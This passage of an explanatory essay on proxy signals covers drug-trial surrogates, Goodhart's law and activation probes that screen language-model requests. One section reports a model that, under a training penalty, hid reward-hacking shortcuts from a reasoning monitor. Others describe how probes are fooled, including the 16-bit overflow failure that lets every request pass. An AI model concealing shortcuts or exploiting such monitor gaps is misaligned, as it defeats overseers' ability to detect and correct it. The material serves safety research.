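The trial does not show that the extra beats were harmless, because each drug it tested did more than suppress them. Maloney points out that beta blockers, an older class of heart drug, improved survival in similar patients, apparently for reasons unrelated to the extra beats.

### How a good predictor can hide a harmful treatment

An invented example shows how a signal can keep predicting deaths while a drug that improves it causes more of them. Suppose that of 1,000 untreated patients, 400 have many extra heartbeats and 10 per cent of them die. The other 600 have few, and 5 per cent of them die, for a total of 70 deaths. Another 1,000 similar patients take a drug that leaves only 100 with many extra heartbeats. Of those 100, 15 per cent die, and of the other 900, 9 per cent die, for a total of 96 deaths.

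Extra beats predict death within each group. People who have them are twice as likely to die in the untreated group and two thirds more likely to die in the treated group, yet the drug has killed 26 people.

The same improvement in the signal could have led to other results:

| | Many extra beats | Few extra beats | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 400 patients, 10% die | 600 patients, 5% die | 70 |
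| Cause: the beats kill, and the drug only suppresses them | 100 patients, 10% die | 900 patients, 5% die | 55 |
| Common effect: the drug suppresses beats but changes nobody's risk | 100 patients, 10% die | 900 patients, 6.7% die | 70 |
| Side effect: the drug suppresses beats and does harm in another way | 100 patients, 15% die | 900 patients, 9% die | 96 |

In the common-effect row, 300 patients move into the group with few extra beats but keep their old 10 per cent risk of death. That group of 900 therefore has 30 deaths among the newcomers and 30 among the original 600. A trial that measured only extra beats could not tell the three drugs apart.

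The harmful drug would also make a gate that used the same signal less effective. Suppose a hospital closely monitors every patient with many extra beats. Without treatment, this rule picks out 40 of the 70 patients who will die, or 57 per cent. With the drug, it picks out 15 of the 96 who will die, or 16 per cent.

Statisticians call this pattern the *surrogate paradox*. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule it out. Applied to extra beats, they require that:

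- patients with more extra beats die at least as often as those with fewer, in both the treated and the untreated group;
- the treatment does not increase the number of extra beats;
- at every level of extra beats, treated patients die no more often than untreated ones.

The harmful drug meets the first two conditions but fails the third, since 15 per cent is more than 10 and 9 per cent is more than 5. But a trial that measures only extra beats can't test the third condition, which requires counting deaths.

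### Prentice's criterion

*Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989), published in the same year as the trial's first results, set out the best-known criterion for a surrogate. A signal is a surrogate for the true outcome if a test of whether the treatment affects the signal is also a valid test of whether it affects that outcome.

To make this definition usable, Prentice proposed two conditions. The signal must predict the outcome, and it must capture the whole effect of the treatment. For deaths, the second condition is:

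P(death | signal, treatment) = P(death | signal)

Once a doctor knows a patient's signal, knowing which treatment the patient received should not improve the prediction of whether the patient will die. Of the three drugs, only the one in the cause row passes this test. With or without it, 10 per cent of patients with many extra beats die, as do 5 per cent of those with few.

The second condition is much harder to meet than the first. Fleming and DeMets report that CD4 cell counts, a measure of the immune system in people with HIV, failed it in several trials. *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) describes a large trial in which the drug zidovudine changed the CD4 count of patients without symptoms, but not how fast they became ill or died.

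A signal can also miss a benefit. In a trial for chronic granulomatous disease, an inherited immune disorder, interferon gamma protected patients well against serious infections. The laboratory markers that doctors had expected to explain the benefit did not change, so a safety gate based on those markers would have rejected a useful drug.

One weakness of the criterion is that it applies only to the treatments being compared, as Prentice made clear. Blood pressure might be a good surrogate for heart disease in a trial of blood pressure drugs, but it would probably be a poor one in a trial of cholesterol drugs, which work through a different mechanism.

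Researchers must also show that no effect is left over, but a small trial can easily miss one. If the harmful drug raised the death rate among patients with few extra beats from 5 to 9 per cent, a trial with 100 such patients in each group would have, on average, 5 deaths without the drug and 9 with it. That difference could easily be due to chance. Molenberghs and colleagues (2002) add that the two conditions match Prentice's definition only when the signal and the outcome each have two possible values.

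A signal that meets the criterion can still mislead about individual patients. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) constructs an example in which the criterion holds for the whole group, but the treatment harms some of the people whose signal it improves.

### Comparing effects across many trials

Later statisticians analyzed many trials together instead of one at a time. For each trial that measured both the signal and the outcome, they compared how much the treatment changed each one. If treatments that improved the signal more also prevented more deaths, researchers can predict the result of a new trial from the change in the signal.

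Suppose that across 20 trials, each one-point fall in a signal was associated with a 2 per cent reduction in deaths, and that predictions for a new trial have a margin of error of 8 percentage points. A drug that lowers the signal by three points should reduce deaths by 6 per cent, but it could increase them by 2 per cent. To be reasonably confident of any benefit, researchers would need a fall of more than four points. Like a reactor's ratio limit, this threshold allows for the error seen in past tests.

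Cholesterol treatment shows why many trials can be more informative than one. Fleming and DeMets describe an analysis of 50 trials of diets and drugs that lowered cholesterol by 10 per cent on average. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9 per cent, but deaths from other causes rose by 24 per cent and total deaths rose by 1 per cent. In a later trial in patients with heart disease, simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25 per cent and total deaths by 30 per cent. The benefit depended on how doctors lowered cholesterol, or perhaps on how much they lowered it.

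The method is weakest when applied to a new treatment. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) describes a common situation in which an earlier study measured both the signal and the outcome, but a new one measures only the signal. Researchers then have to assume that the two are still related in the same way. They can calculate how far that relationship would have to change before an improvement in the signal could hide harm, but they still have to judge whether a change that large is likely. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (2026) states that the surrogate paradox can occur whichever method researchers used to validate the signal.

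Regulators partly deal with this by requiring more evidence after approval. Ayupova, Solovyeva and colleagues (2025) explain in *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* that the US Food and Drug Administration can approve a drug for a serious illness when its surrogate is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, and then require further studies. In 2023 the agency approved lecanemab for Alzheimer's disease because the drug reduced amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. It granted full approval after later data confirmed a benefit.

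### Injury rates at Texas City

Organisations can also improve a signal and leave the danger in place. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid overflowed through a vent and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180.

BP then set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety at its American refineries. The panel's 2007 report found that BP had stressed personal safety and greatly reduced its injury rates, but had not given the same attention to process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and toxic leaks. The company had mistaken its improving injury rates for evidence that process safety was acceptable.

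Managers had reason to trust the injury rate. Explosions are too rare to count from year to year, while injuries are frequent enough to show a trend. A careless site may well have both more injuries and more dangerous equipment, so the injury rate is a plausible predictor when nobody is trying to change it. But the usual ways of reducing injuries, such as handrails, gloves and driving rules, do nothing to stop a tower from overfilling. This is the common-effect problem again, and if a manager diverts money and attention from maintenance to reducing injuries, greater danger could become a side effect.

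The panel recommended that BP track process safety with its own indicators. These can include small leaks, overdue inspections and failed tests of safety devices, which are closer to the causes of an explosion but are still proxies. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) warn in *Unsafe at any AUC* that organisations can come to perform risk management activities as an end in themselves. A refinery could, for example, complete all its inspections on time by shortening them.

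### A penalty on a model's written reasoning

Something similar happened by accident while Google was training a language model. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of misbehaviour. One sign is a plan to take a shortcut, which means scoring well without doing the task as intended.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. A monitor that could detect a shortcut only when the reasoning mentioned it could therefore catch at most about 64 per cent of shortcuts, down from 89 per cent.

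Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Developers can still read the reasoning and act on what they find, for instance by correcting the task that rewarded the shortcut. However, if they keep changing the training until the reasoning shows no problems, they may again select for models that leave the shortcuts out of their reasoning.

### Goodhart's law

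In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about attempts to control the money supply, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. The better-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), separate four ways in which this can happen.

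Measurement error alone can produce the *regressional* variant, without bad behaviour or a hidden cause. Suppose the cement works buys the smoothest of 100 fans, and sensor error accounts for half the variance in the test readings. If the chosen fan reads 2 mm/s below average, its true vibration is probably only about 1 mm/s below average, because the owners have partly selected for sensor error that made the fan look smoother than it is.

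The *extremal* variant occurs when someone pushes a signal beyond the range in which it predicted well. Lowering a patient's systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two figures in a reading) from 180 to 140 usually helps, but lowering it to 60 would deprive the organs of blood.

In the *causal* variant, people change a signal that does not cause the outcome, as the contractor did by bracing the bearing housing. The heart drugs are another example, and they also had a harmful side effect.

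In the *adversarial* variant, someone has a different goal from the people who set the target. Workers who lose a bonus for reporting an injury may stop reporting injuries. The reported injury rate then falls even though just as many people get hurt.

More accurate sensors reduce the regressional problem, and staying within the validated range guards against the extremal one. Neither would have helped with the heart drugs. Doctors measured the extra beats well, but researchers found the harm only by counting deaths in a randomised trial.

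### Why doctors still trust blood pressure

Goodhart's law describes a risk, and some surrogates have held up under decades of optimization. Lowering blood pressure brings a patient no immediate benefit, but by 1993 Ellenberg called it a well-accepted surrogate, and trials of new blood pressure drugs only had to show that the drugs lowered blood pressure.

Trials that counted strokes, heart attacks and deaths validated blood pressure as a signal. Fleming and DeMets cite an early large study in which stepped treatment, beginning with diuretics, reduced total deaths by 17 per cent among patients with mildly raised pressure. A later trial of low-dose diuretics in older people confirmed the benefits. A 2021 pooled analysis in *The Lancet*, covering 48 randomised trials and about 345,000 participants, found that lowering systolic pressure by 5 mmHg reduced the risk of a major cardiovascular event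 by about 10 per cent.

This record differs from the case for suppressing extra heartbeats in three ways. Researchers had deliberately changed the signal and counted the outcome, rather than only observing that the two were correlated. They had done so with several kinds of drug that lower blood pressure in different ways, so the benefit was unlikely to come from a peculiarity of one of them. A causal path was also plausible, because high blood pressure strains and damages blood vessels.

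A signal validated for some drugs is not automatically valid for a new one. In 1996 Fleming and DeMets objected that two newer classes of blood pressure drugs, ACE inhibitors and calcium channel blockers, had captured nearly half the market without any completed randomised trial of whether they prevented heart disease in people who did not already have it. Early studies suggested that calcium channel blockers might increase heart attacks.

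ALLHAT, a trial with more than 33,000 participants, answered much of that objection in 2002. Patients on a calcium channel blocker had heart attacks and coronary deaths at about the same rate as patients on a diuretic, but they developed heart failure more often. Their blood pressure readings alone would not have predicted that difference.

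## Activation probes that screen requests to language models

An activation probe works much like the trip on the cement works' fan. It reads numbers that a language model already computes, just as the fan's sensor measures vibration that the machine already produces. Nobody can fully explain the model's numbers, so developers rely on tests that link them to the hazard.

A language model could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into a company's computers. Developers train models to refuse such requests, but the training is not reliable enough on its own. A second language model can check every request, but this may double the computation required if it is as capable as the first. Probes require much less computation. In 2025 Anthropic found that linear probes, the simplest type, added almost none and performed about as well as a separate classifier 2 per cent of the size of the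 monitored model.

### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer produces a new list of numbers, often several thousand long, for every token. These numbers, called *activations*, depend on the token and the text before it, but people can rarely say what any single number means.

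A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. Suppose a token had only three activations, 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5, and the probe had weights of 1.5, −0.5 and 0 and a constant of −2:

Score = (1.5 × 2.0) + (−0.5 × −1.0) + (0 × 0.5) − 2 = 1.5

The formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^−score) converts this to a value between 0 and 1, here 0.82.

To find the probe's weights, developers collect requests that people have labelled harmful or harmless, run them through the language model and save the activations. A computer then compares the probe's outputs with the labels and adjusts the probe's weights to reduce the error, usually hundreds of times. The language model does not change during this training.

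### Combining scores over many tokens

The probe scores each token, but the gate needs one score for the whole request. Suppose ordinary tokens score 0, and a harmful passage contains four tokens in a row that score 8 each. The table shows how five methods would score a short and a long request containing that passage. The last column shows their scores for a harmless request in which one token, perhaps an alarming word, scores 8.

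| Method | Harmful, 20 tokens | Harmful, 100,000 tokens | Harmless, 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | 1.6 | 0.0003 | 0.4 |
| Attention | 7.7 | 0.03 | 6.7 |
| Highest moving average | 7.5 | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| Highest mean of any 10 tokens in a row | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Maximum | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

In a long request, the four harmful tokens barely affect the mean because the other 99,996 tokens are ordinary. An attention probe takes a weighted mean and learns which tokens should count for more. In this example, each high-scoring token has 100 times the weight of an ordinary one, but that is still too little to offset the dilution in the long request.

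The moving average gives half its weight to the newest token and half to the previous average, so it rises from 4 to 6, 7 and 7.5 over the harmful passage. The probe then takes the highest value the average reached. This method and the maximum do not suffer from dilution, but a long harmless text gives them many more chances to pick up a stray high score. Repeated checks with a fan's trip have the same problem.

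When the combined score passes the threshold, the system can refuse the request, send it for a closer check or pass it to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a system that re-routes a request from Fable 5 to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, when a classifier detects a restricted biology task. The classifiers are small AI systems, but a probe's score could trigger the same action. A probe can also score a request before the model writes any of the answer, because the model computes the request's activations first.

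### Google's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to detect because they resemble ones that security engineers may make in their everyday work, such as asking how a famous break-in worked or asking for a program to be checked for weaknesses.

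The probes read activations from a layer halfway through the model. Their 3,175 training examples included no very long texts, because saving activations for such texts takes a lot of memory. The test set did include very long texts, which the researchers made by combining short requests with large collections of computer code. The harmless texts among these averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

They chose each probe's threshold by minimising a weighted error on separate validation data. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and most users are harmless. A false alarm on a harmless security question counted less than half as much as a missed attack. The table compares some of the classifiers, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to classify the requests.

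| Classifier | False alarms, short ordinary requests | False alarms, long ordinary requests | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Weighted error, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 3.53% |
| Selected new probe | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 2.64% |
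| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 2.04% |

The attention probe was among the better ones on short requests but missed almost nine in ten long attacks. Its false alarm rate of zero on long texts is not evidence of quality, because it rarely flagged any long text. The moving average caught nearly all the long attacks but also stopped more than one in eight long harmless requests.

The selected probe computes an attention-weighted mean within each run of ten tokens and takes the highest result. A harmful passage is therefore averaged only with nearby tokens, however long the text is. Another new design, MultiMax, scores the text using several sets of weights and adds up the highest score from each. Some versions missed no long attacks, but one of them raised false alarms on 82 per cent of long harmless requests.

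Kramár and colleagues also trained an attention probe directly on long texts. It missed only 1.34 per cent of the long attacks, but training cost 22 times as much. They used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to try about 2,500 probe designs. AlphaEvolve found designs similar to MultiMax on its own, and its best probe performed about as well as the selected one.

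These results informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini. The results have wide error bars, partly because a probe's performance depends on the random numbers that start its training. The team trained each design 100 times and kept the version with the lowest validation error. They tested the probes only on the text users send, not on the model's answers. Determined attackers can still get past both probes and language-model classifiers.

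### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

Because attacks are rare, most of a probe's alarms would be false. If 1 request in 10,000 were an attack, and all of them were short, only about 1.3 per cent of the selected probe's alarms would be real. If every flagged request were refused, most refusals would go to ordinary users.

A *cascade* uses the probe for clear cases and a language model for the rest. The system allows requests that score below a lower threshold, blocks those that score above an upper one, and sends those in between to the language model, which decides whether to allow them.

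To choose the thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start from a system that sends every request to the language model. They then let the probe decide the requests with the lowest and highest probe scores, expanding at each step from whichever end adds the least error per language model call avoided. Sometimes this reduces the error, because the probe correctly classifies some requests that the language model gets wrong.

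The best cascade with Flash had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. It sent Flash about 8 per cent of requests according to the main results, but about 3 per cent according to an appendix. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade beat Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost, which would mean sending Flash only about 2 per cent of requests if those were of average length. The saving is large on any of these figures, but the gain in accuracy is less certain because most of the error bars overlap.

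A cascade can beat both its parts only if they make different mistakes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes Anthropic's defences, found that the errors of a probe and a separate classifier were more independent of each other than those of two separate classifiers. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often, which matters less when a second stage can clear them. But the second stage never receives an attack that scores below the lower threshold, so it can't correct the probe's most confident misses.

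### Why a good ranking may not give a usable alarm

Gao asks whether probes that rank cases well also work as gates with fixed thresholds. In each of four settings, Gao compares a monitor that uses only visible information, such as the words of the request, with one that also uses activations. Gao sets the thresholds on separate harmless cases so that, with 95 per cent confidence, at most 5 or 10 per cent of harmless cases would cause a false alarm.

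| Setting | What the monitor predicts | AUROC with activations | Detection at 5% budget, visible information only | Detection at 5% budget, with activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | Whether a request involves high stakes | 0.957 | 38% | 64% |
| LASR | Whether the model will refuse a request | 0.935 | 61% | 72% |
| AgentDojo | Whether an AI agent will obey a planted instruction | 0.799 | 5% | 3% |
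| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether an agent working in a browser will fail its task | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold |

Activations helped in the first two settings. Some requests in LASR's test set had also appeared in training, but the gain remained when Gao looked only at the 762 new ones. The improvements were smaller at the 10 per cent budget, and the improvement for Models Under Pressure could be due to chance. Neither monitor met Gao's target of detecting 80 per cent of the hazardous cases at both budgets.

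AgentDojo tests agents that use tools such as email and messaging. The data that a tool returns contains a planted instruction, and the monitor has to predict whether the agent will carry it out. The monitor that scored an AUROC of 0.92 yet detected none of 38 hazardous cases at the 5 per cent threshold was tested on AgentDojo. It was a secondary design that averaged activations over the whole request. The AUROC compared single attempts, while the alarm rates covered cases of ten attempts each. One high score among the harmless attempts causes a false alarm for the whole case, so the threshold had to be high.

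AgentDojo is also the setting where the false-alarm rate was about twice the 10 per cent budget. The main activation monitor raised 14 false alarms in 75 cases (18.7 per cent), and the combined monitor and the one without activations each raised 15 (20 per cent). This is unlikely to be bad luck, because the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2 per cent if the test cases had resembled the 100 used to set the threshold. The new tasks probably differed in a way that raised the scores of harmless cases.

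The alarms also came mostly from tasks that used the messaging service Slack. At the 5 per cent budget, every correct detection was in these tasks. The monitor without activations had a false alarm rate of 14 per cent on them but under 3 per cent overall. A gate can therefore meet its budget on average while one group of users gets most of the interruptions.

For ST-WebAgentBench, Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases for setting a threshold. That is too few for a 5 per cent budget, which needs 59, or even a 10 per cent budget, which needs 29. The policy therefore *abstained*, setting no threshold and raising no alarms. Reporting a false alarm rate of zero would have been misleading, because a gate that is switched off also has a rate of zero.

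Gao sorts the claims that such studies can support into three levels:

- **Representation accessibility:** a probe ranks new cases well, so the activations contain usable information about the target.
- **Restricted predictive value:** adding activations improves on a good monitor that uses only what was visible at the same moment.
- **Alarm-policy validity:** a threshold fixed in advance keeps false alarms within budget and detects enough hazards, in a test with enough independent cases.

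Models Under Pressure and LASR reached restricted predictive value. AgentDojo and ST-WebAgentBench reached only representation accessibility, and no setting supported a valid alarm policy. The four settings are not a random sample, so they do not show how often probes fail in practice. The two agent studies used a single layer of one small model. The AgentDojo test had 38 hazardous cases, below the planned minimum of 40.

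The benefit that Gao found from using activations is practical. The model has already done much of the work of interpreting the request, and the probe can reuse that work with little extra computation. Because the model computes its activations from the text, an ideal monitor with the same text could do at least as well.

Developers who compare probes by AUROC can also choose the wrong one. In one exploratory test on LASR, Gao trained a probe to do well at low false alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10 per cent budget it detected 81 per cent of cases instead of 78, with fewer false alarms. A similar attempt at the 5 per cent budget made detection worse.

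### Does the probe detect harm, or only the topic?

A probe can score well by detecting a feature that merely correlates with harm in its training data. If the harmful examples are mostly about hacking and the harmless ones about cooking, a probe that detects the topic of hacking will appear to detect harm very well. Researchers call this *shortcut learning*. The topic is a proxy like the one that failed in the heart trials, because it predicts harm only while requests resemble the training set.

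In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested probes that classified more than 98 per cent of cases correctly when the test cases came from the same data sets as the training cases. On other sets of harmful requests, the probes' accuracy usually fell below 50 per cent and sometimes close to zero. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original data.

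To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues made harmful requests harmless but kept their form, for example by changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63 to 92 per cent of these as harmful. When the researchers also changed the phrasing, accuracy rose to between 83 and 100 per cent. The probes had evidently learned to associate a style of request with harm.

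They also raised false alarms on 40 to 80 per cent of the harmless requests in XSTest, a set of questions with alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process. But Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, got false alarms on at most 1.2 per cent of the same requests. Schwarz trained the probes differently, by subtracting the average activations of 100 harmless requests from those of 100 harmful ones and using the difference as the weights.

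Schwarz's probes failed a stricter test, in which he paired each of 70 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic and in a similar form. For example, one request might ask for help spreading a malicious program, and its partner for help analysing the program after an attack. The probes for five language models had AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999 on the original mix of topics, but 0.701 to 0.860 on the pairs. With their original thresholds, the probes caught at least 94 per cent of the harmful requests but also blocked 69 to 99 per cent of the harmless ones, including 69 of the 70 for Llama 3.1 8B.

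The probes retained some information about harm, since the harmful request scored higher than its partner in 83 to 93 per cent of the pairs. But ranking each pair correctly does not guarantee that a single threshold will separate harmful requests from harmless ones. If one pair scores 9 and 8 and another scores 6 and 5, any threshold low enough to catch the harmful 6 also flags the harmless 8, because the topic changes the scores more than the harm does.

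Changing the type of probe did not solve the problem. Three other types trained on the same broad data blocked at most 21 per cent of the harmless requests, but caught only 20 to 67 per cent of the harmful ones. Changing the training data helped much more, with AUROC rising to between 0.980 and 0.995 when Schwarz trained probes on the matched pairs and tested them on pairs left out of training. The activations contained the information needed to separate harmful from harmless requests, but the broad data did little to train the probes to use it.

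However, classifiers that used only the words also reached about 0.95 after training on the pairs, so part of the improvement may come from wording. Better training also cannot supply facts missing from the request. A probe cannot check whether a person who claims to be investigating an attack has permission to do so.

A similar problem appeared in a test of agents that read web pages from screenshots. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, trained a probe to detect pages with a banner containing a malicious instruction. It distinguished these from clean pages with an AUROC of 0.998. The researchers then replaced the instruction with gibberish of the same length, font and position. The probe scored the gibberish banners almost the same as the malicious ones, and its AUROC for telling the two apart was 0.489, no better than chance.

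The probe distinguished the malicious banners from plain coloured rectangles (0.990) better than from banners with harmless instructions (0.718). So it had mostly learned to detect banners with text, though it may have picked up some of the text's meaning. For instructions hidden in text instead of pictures, a classifier using only four simple facts, such as input length, got a perfect score and beat the probe. The planted text had always made the input longer. The study covers one model and 20 test tasks, so Li and colleagues present it as a cautionary case.

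Tests like these are the closest equivalent for probes to the trials that validated blood pressure as a signal. They vary either the hazard or its correlates while holding the other fixed. An evaluation on a broad mixture of requests lacks this control, even if the AUROC is high.

### Rounding errors and missing readings

Probes also have a form of instrument error. Graphics processors round numbers differently depending on how many requests they handle at once and which number format they use, so the same request can produce slightly different activations at busy and quiet times.

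Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 probes on three small open models and compared their verdicts under different settings. When the probes read only the user's text, about 1 in 1,300 verdicts changed (0.076 per cent). Most of these cases were very close to the threshold, and the ranking of cases hardly changed.

While the model was writing its answer, 2.8 per cent of the probe's verdicts changed. Tiny rounding differences sometimes led the model to pick a different word, after which the two answers diverged. Where they had diverged, 12.9 per cent of verdicts changed, compared with at most 0.15 per cent where the words stayed the same, so the changes came mostly from differences in the text, not from instability in the probe. The tasks were simple (sorting film reviews and detecting spam), so the rates may differ for a safety gate.

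One combination failed completely. The activations of Gemma-3-4B grew too large for a common 16-bit format, and at the three deeper layers that Khatri recorded, every value became "not a number", a marker for an invalid result. In most programming languages, checking whether such a value exceeds a threshold returns "false". A gate that blocks requests only when the score exceeds a threshold would therefore let every request through, just as a cut cable that reads 0 mm/s would keep the fan running. Developers can prevent this by checking that the score is a valid number and deciding in advance what the gate should do when it is not.

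Probes also depend on the version of the model they were trained on, and *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) examines what happens to them when developers update the model.

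## Gates for AI in breast screening, cars, fusion and robots

Researchers have mostly tested activation probes on saved requests. Other gates that involve AI have a track record of use with patients, drivers and experimental machines. Most of these gates use a machine-learned score as the signal. In cars, the gate checks whether a person is still supervising the automation.

| Gate | Hazard | Signal | Threshold | Protective action |
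|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening (MASAI trial) | Screening misses a cancer | AI risk score from 1 to 10 | A score of 10 | A second radiologist reads the images |
| Tesla's Autopilot before its 2023 recall | A crash while the driver is not watching | Force on the steering wheel | Too little force for too long | Warnings, then Autopilot switches off |
| Ford's BlueCruise | A crash while the driver is not watching | Direction of the driver's gaze | More than 5 seconds away from the road | Warnings, then braking |
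| EXL-50U fusion machine | The plasma collapses | Predicted risk of a collapse | Chosen on earlier runs | Steps to limit the damage |
| Simulated robot arm | The robot fails its task | Probe score | Exceeded in 5% of steps on undisturbed runs | Pause, stop or repeat the last movement |

### Breast screening: one reader or two

In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays). The MASAI trial tested using an AI score to limit second readings to the most suspicious images. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, a commercial AI system scored each woman's images from 1 to 10. One radiologist read images scored 1 to 9, and two read images scored 10.

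Mistakes by this gate do fairly little harm. A false alarm takes up a radiologist's time, and if a woman's cancer gets a low score, one person still looks at her images.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reports the trial's final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the investigators randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading, and later excluded 19. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the AI-supported method reduced radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent. That means roughly 112 readings per 100 women instead of 200, so only about one woman in eight got a second reading.

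The investigators also checked for harm during the trial. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, summarises their interim analysis of the first 80,033 women. Doctors called back 2.2 per cent of women in the AI-supported group and 2.0 per cent in the other group, and the false alarm rate was 1.5 per cent in both.

The table combines the final results with the detection figures in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel.

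| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*Interval cancers* are those that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. They were the trial's main outcome, and they test the gate better than the number of cancers detected. Detection can rise because screening finds dangerous cancers earlier, or because it finds very slow cancers that would never have caused trouble, known as *overdiagnosis*. A gate that found many slow cancers but missed a few fast ones would still look better on detection, while the fast ones would show up as interval cancers.

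AI-supported screening detected 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers therefore probably would not have come to light within two years. Radiologists might have found them at the next round, or they might be overdiagnosed. The expert panel leans towards a real benefit, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. This is plausible, but some slow cancers also fit that description. A fall in cancers at the next round would be stronger evidence of a benefit.

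Overdiagnosis would also inflate the share of cancers that screening detected, which is calculated from both counts as 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5 per cent.

The investigators set out to show that AI-supported screening was not much worse, meaning at most 20 per cent more interval cancers. The ratio between the two groups was 0.88 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end is just below the limit of 1.20, so AI-supported screening passed the gate. But the result is compatible with anything from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more, and the 12 per cent cut in the AusDoc headline could be due to chance. The AI-supported group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48). These differences are encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues present them only as descriptions.

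Interval cancers are still a surrogate endpoint for deaths from breast cancer. Some grow so fast that nothing was visible at the screening, so no method of reading could have caught them.

The trial doesn't show how well the score alone sorts images, because radiologists in the AI-supported group also used the AI to find suspicious areas. A retrospective study, *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, looked at the scores of 1,254 known cancers. Of the 949 cancers that screening had detected, 92.7 per cent scored 10, compared with only 40.0 per cent of the 305 interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, the other 7.3 per cent of the detected cancers, about 69, would have had one reader instead of two, so such a gate risks missing some of them.

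The Norwegian researchers also calculated the effect of a less cautious rule, in which no radiologist reads images with scores of 1 to 5. It would have removed 54 per cent of the examinations in their sample from human reading, but lost 1.6 per cent of the detected cancers. The removed examinations also included 24.3 per cent of the interval cancers. Radiologists had already missed those, but they cannot improve on that result if they never read the images.

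### Cars: hands on the wheel, eyes elsewhere

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but a driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. Autopilot checked that the driver was attentive by measuring force on the steering wheel. This signal can miss inattention, since people can rest a hand on the wheel while they look at a phone.

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating after Teslas on Autopilot repeatedly hit stationary emergency vehicles. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) analyses 16 crashes into emergency and road maintenance vehicles. Where there was video, the scene ahead would have been visible for an average of 8 seconds before impact. In all 11 crashes with detailed data, the car registered hands on the wheel, and no driver took evasive action between five and two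 seconds before impact. Nine of these 11 cars gave no attention warning until the last minute before impact, and four of the nine gave none at all during that use of Autopilot.

The investigation grew to cover 956 reported crashes. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) identifies 211 in which the front of the car hit something in its path. Investigators could work out how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of these. The hazard was visible for at least 5 seconds in 59 crashes, and for at least 10 seconds in 19 of those. In 82 per cent of 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. NHTSA concluded that these drivers had crashed even though they met Tesla's criteria for attention. NHTSA's *EA22002 Close Resume* reports at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of the system apparently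 played a role.

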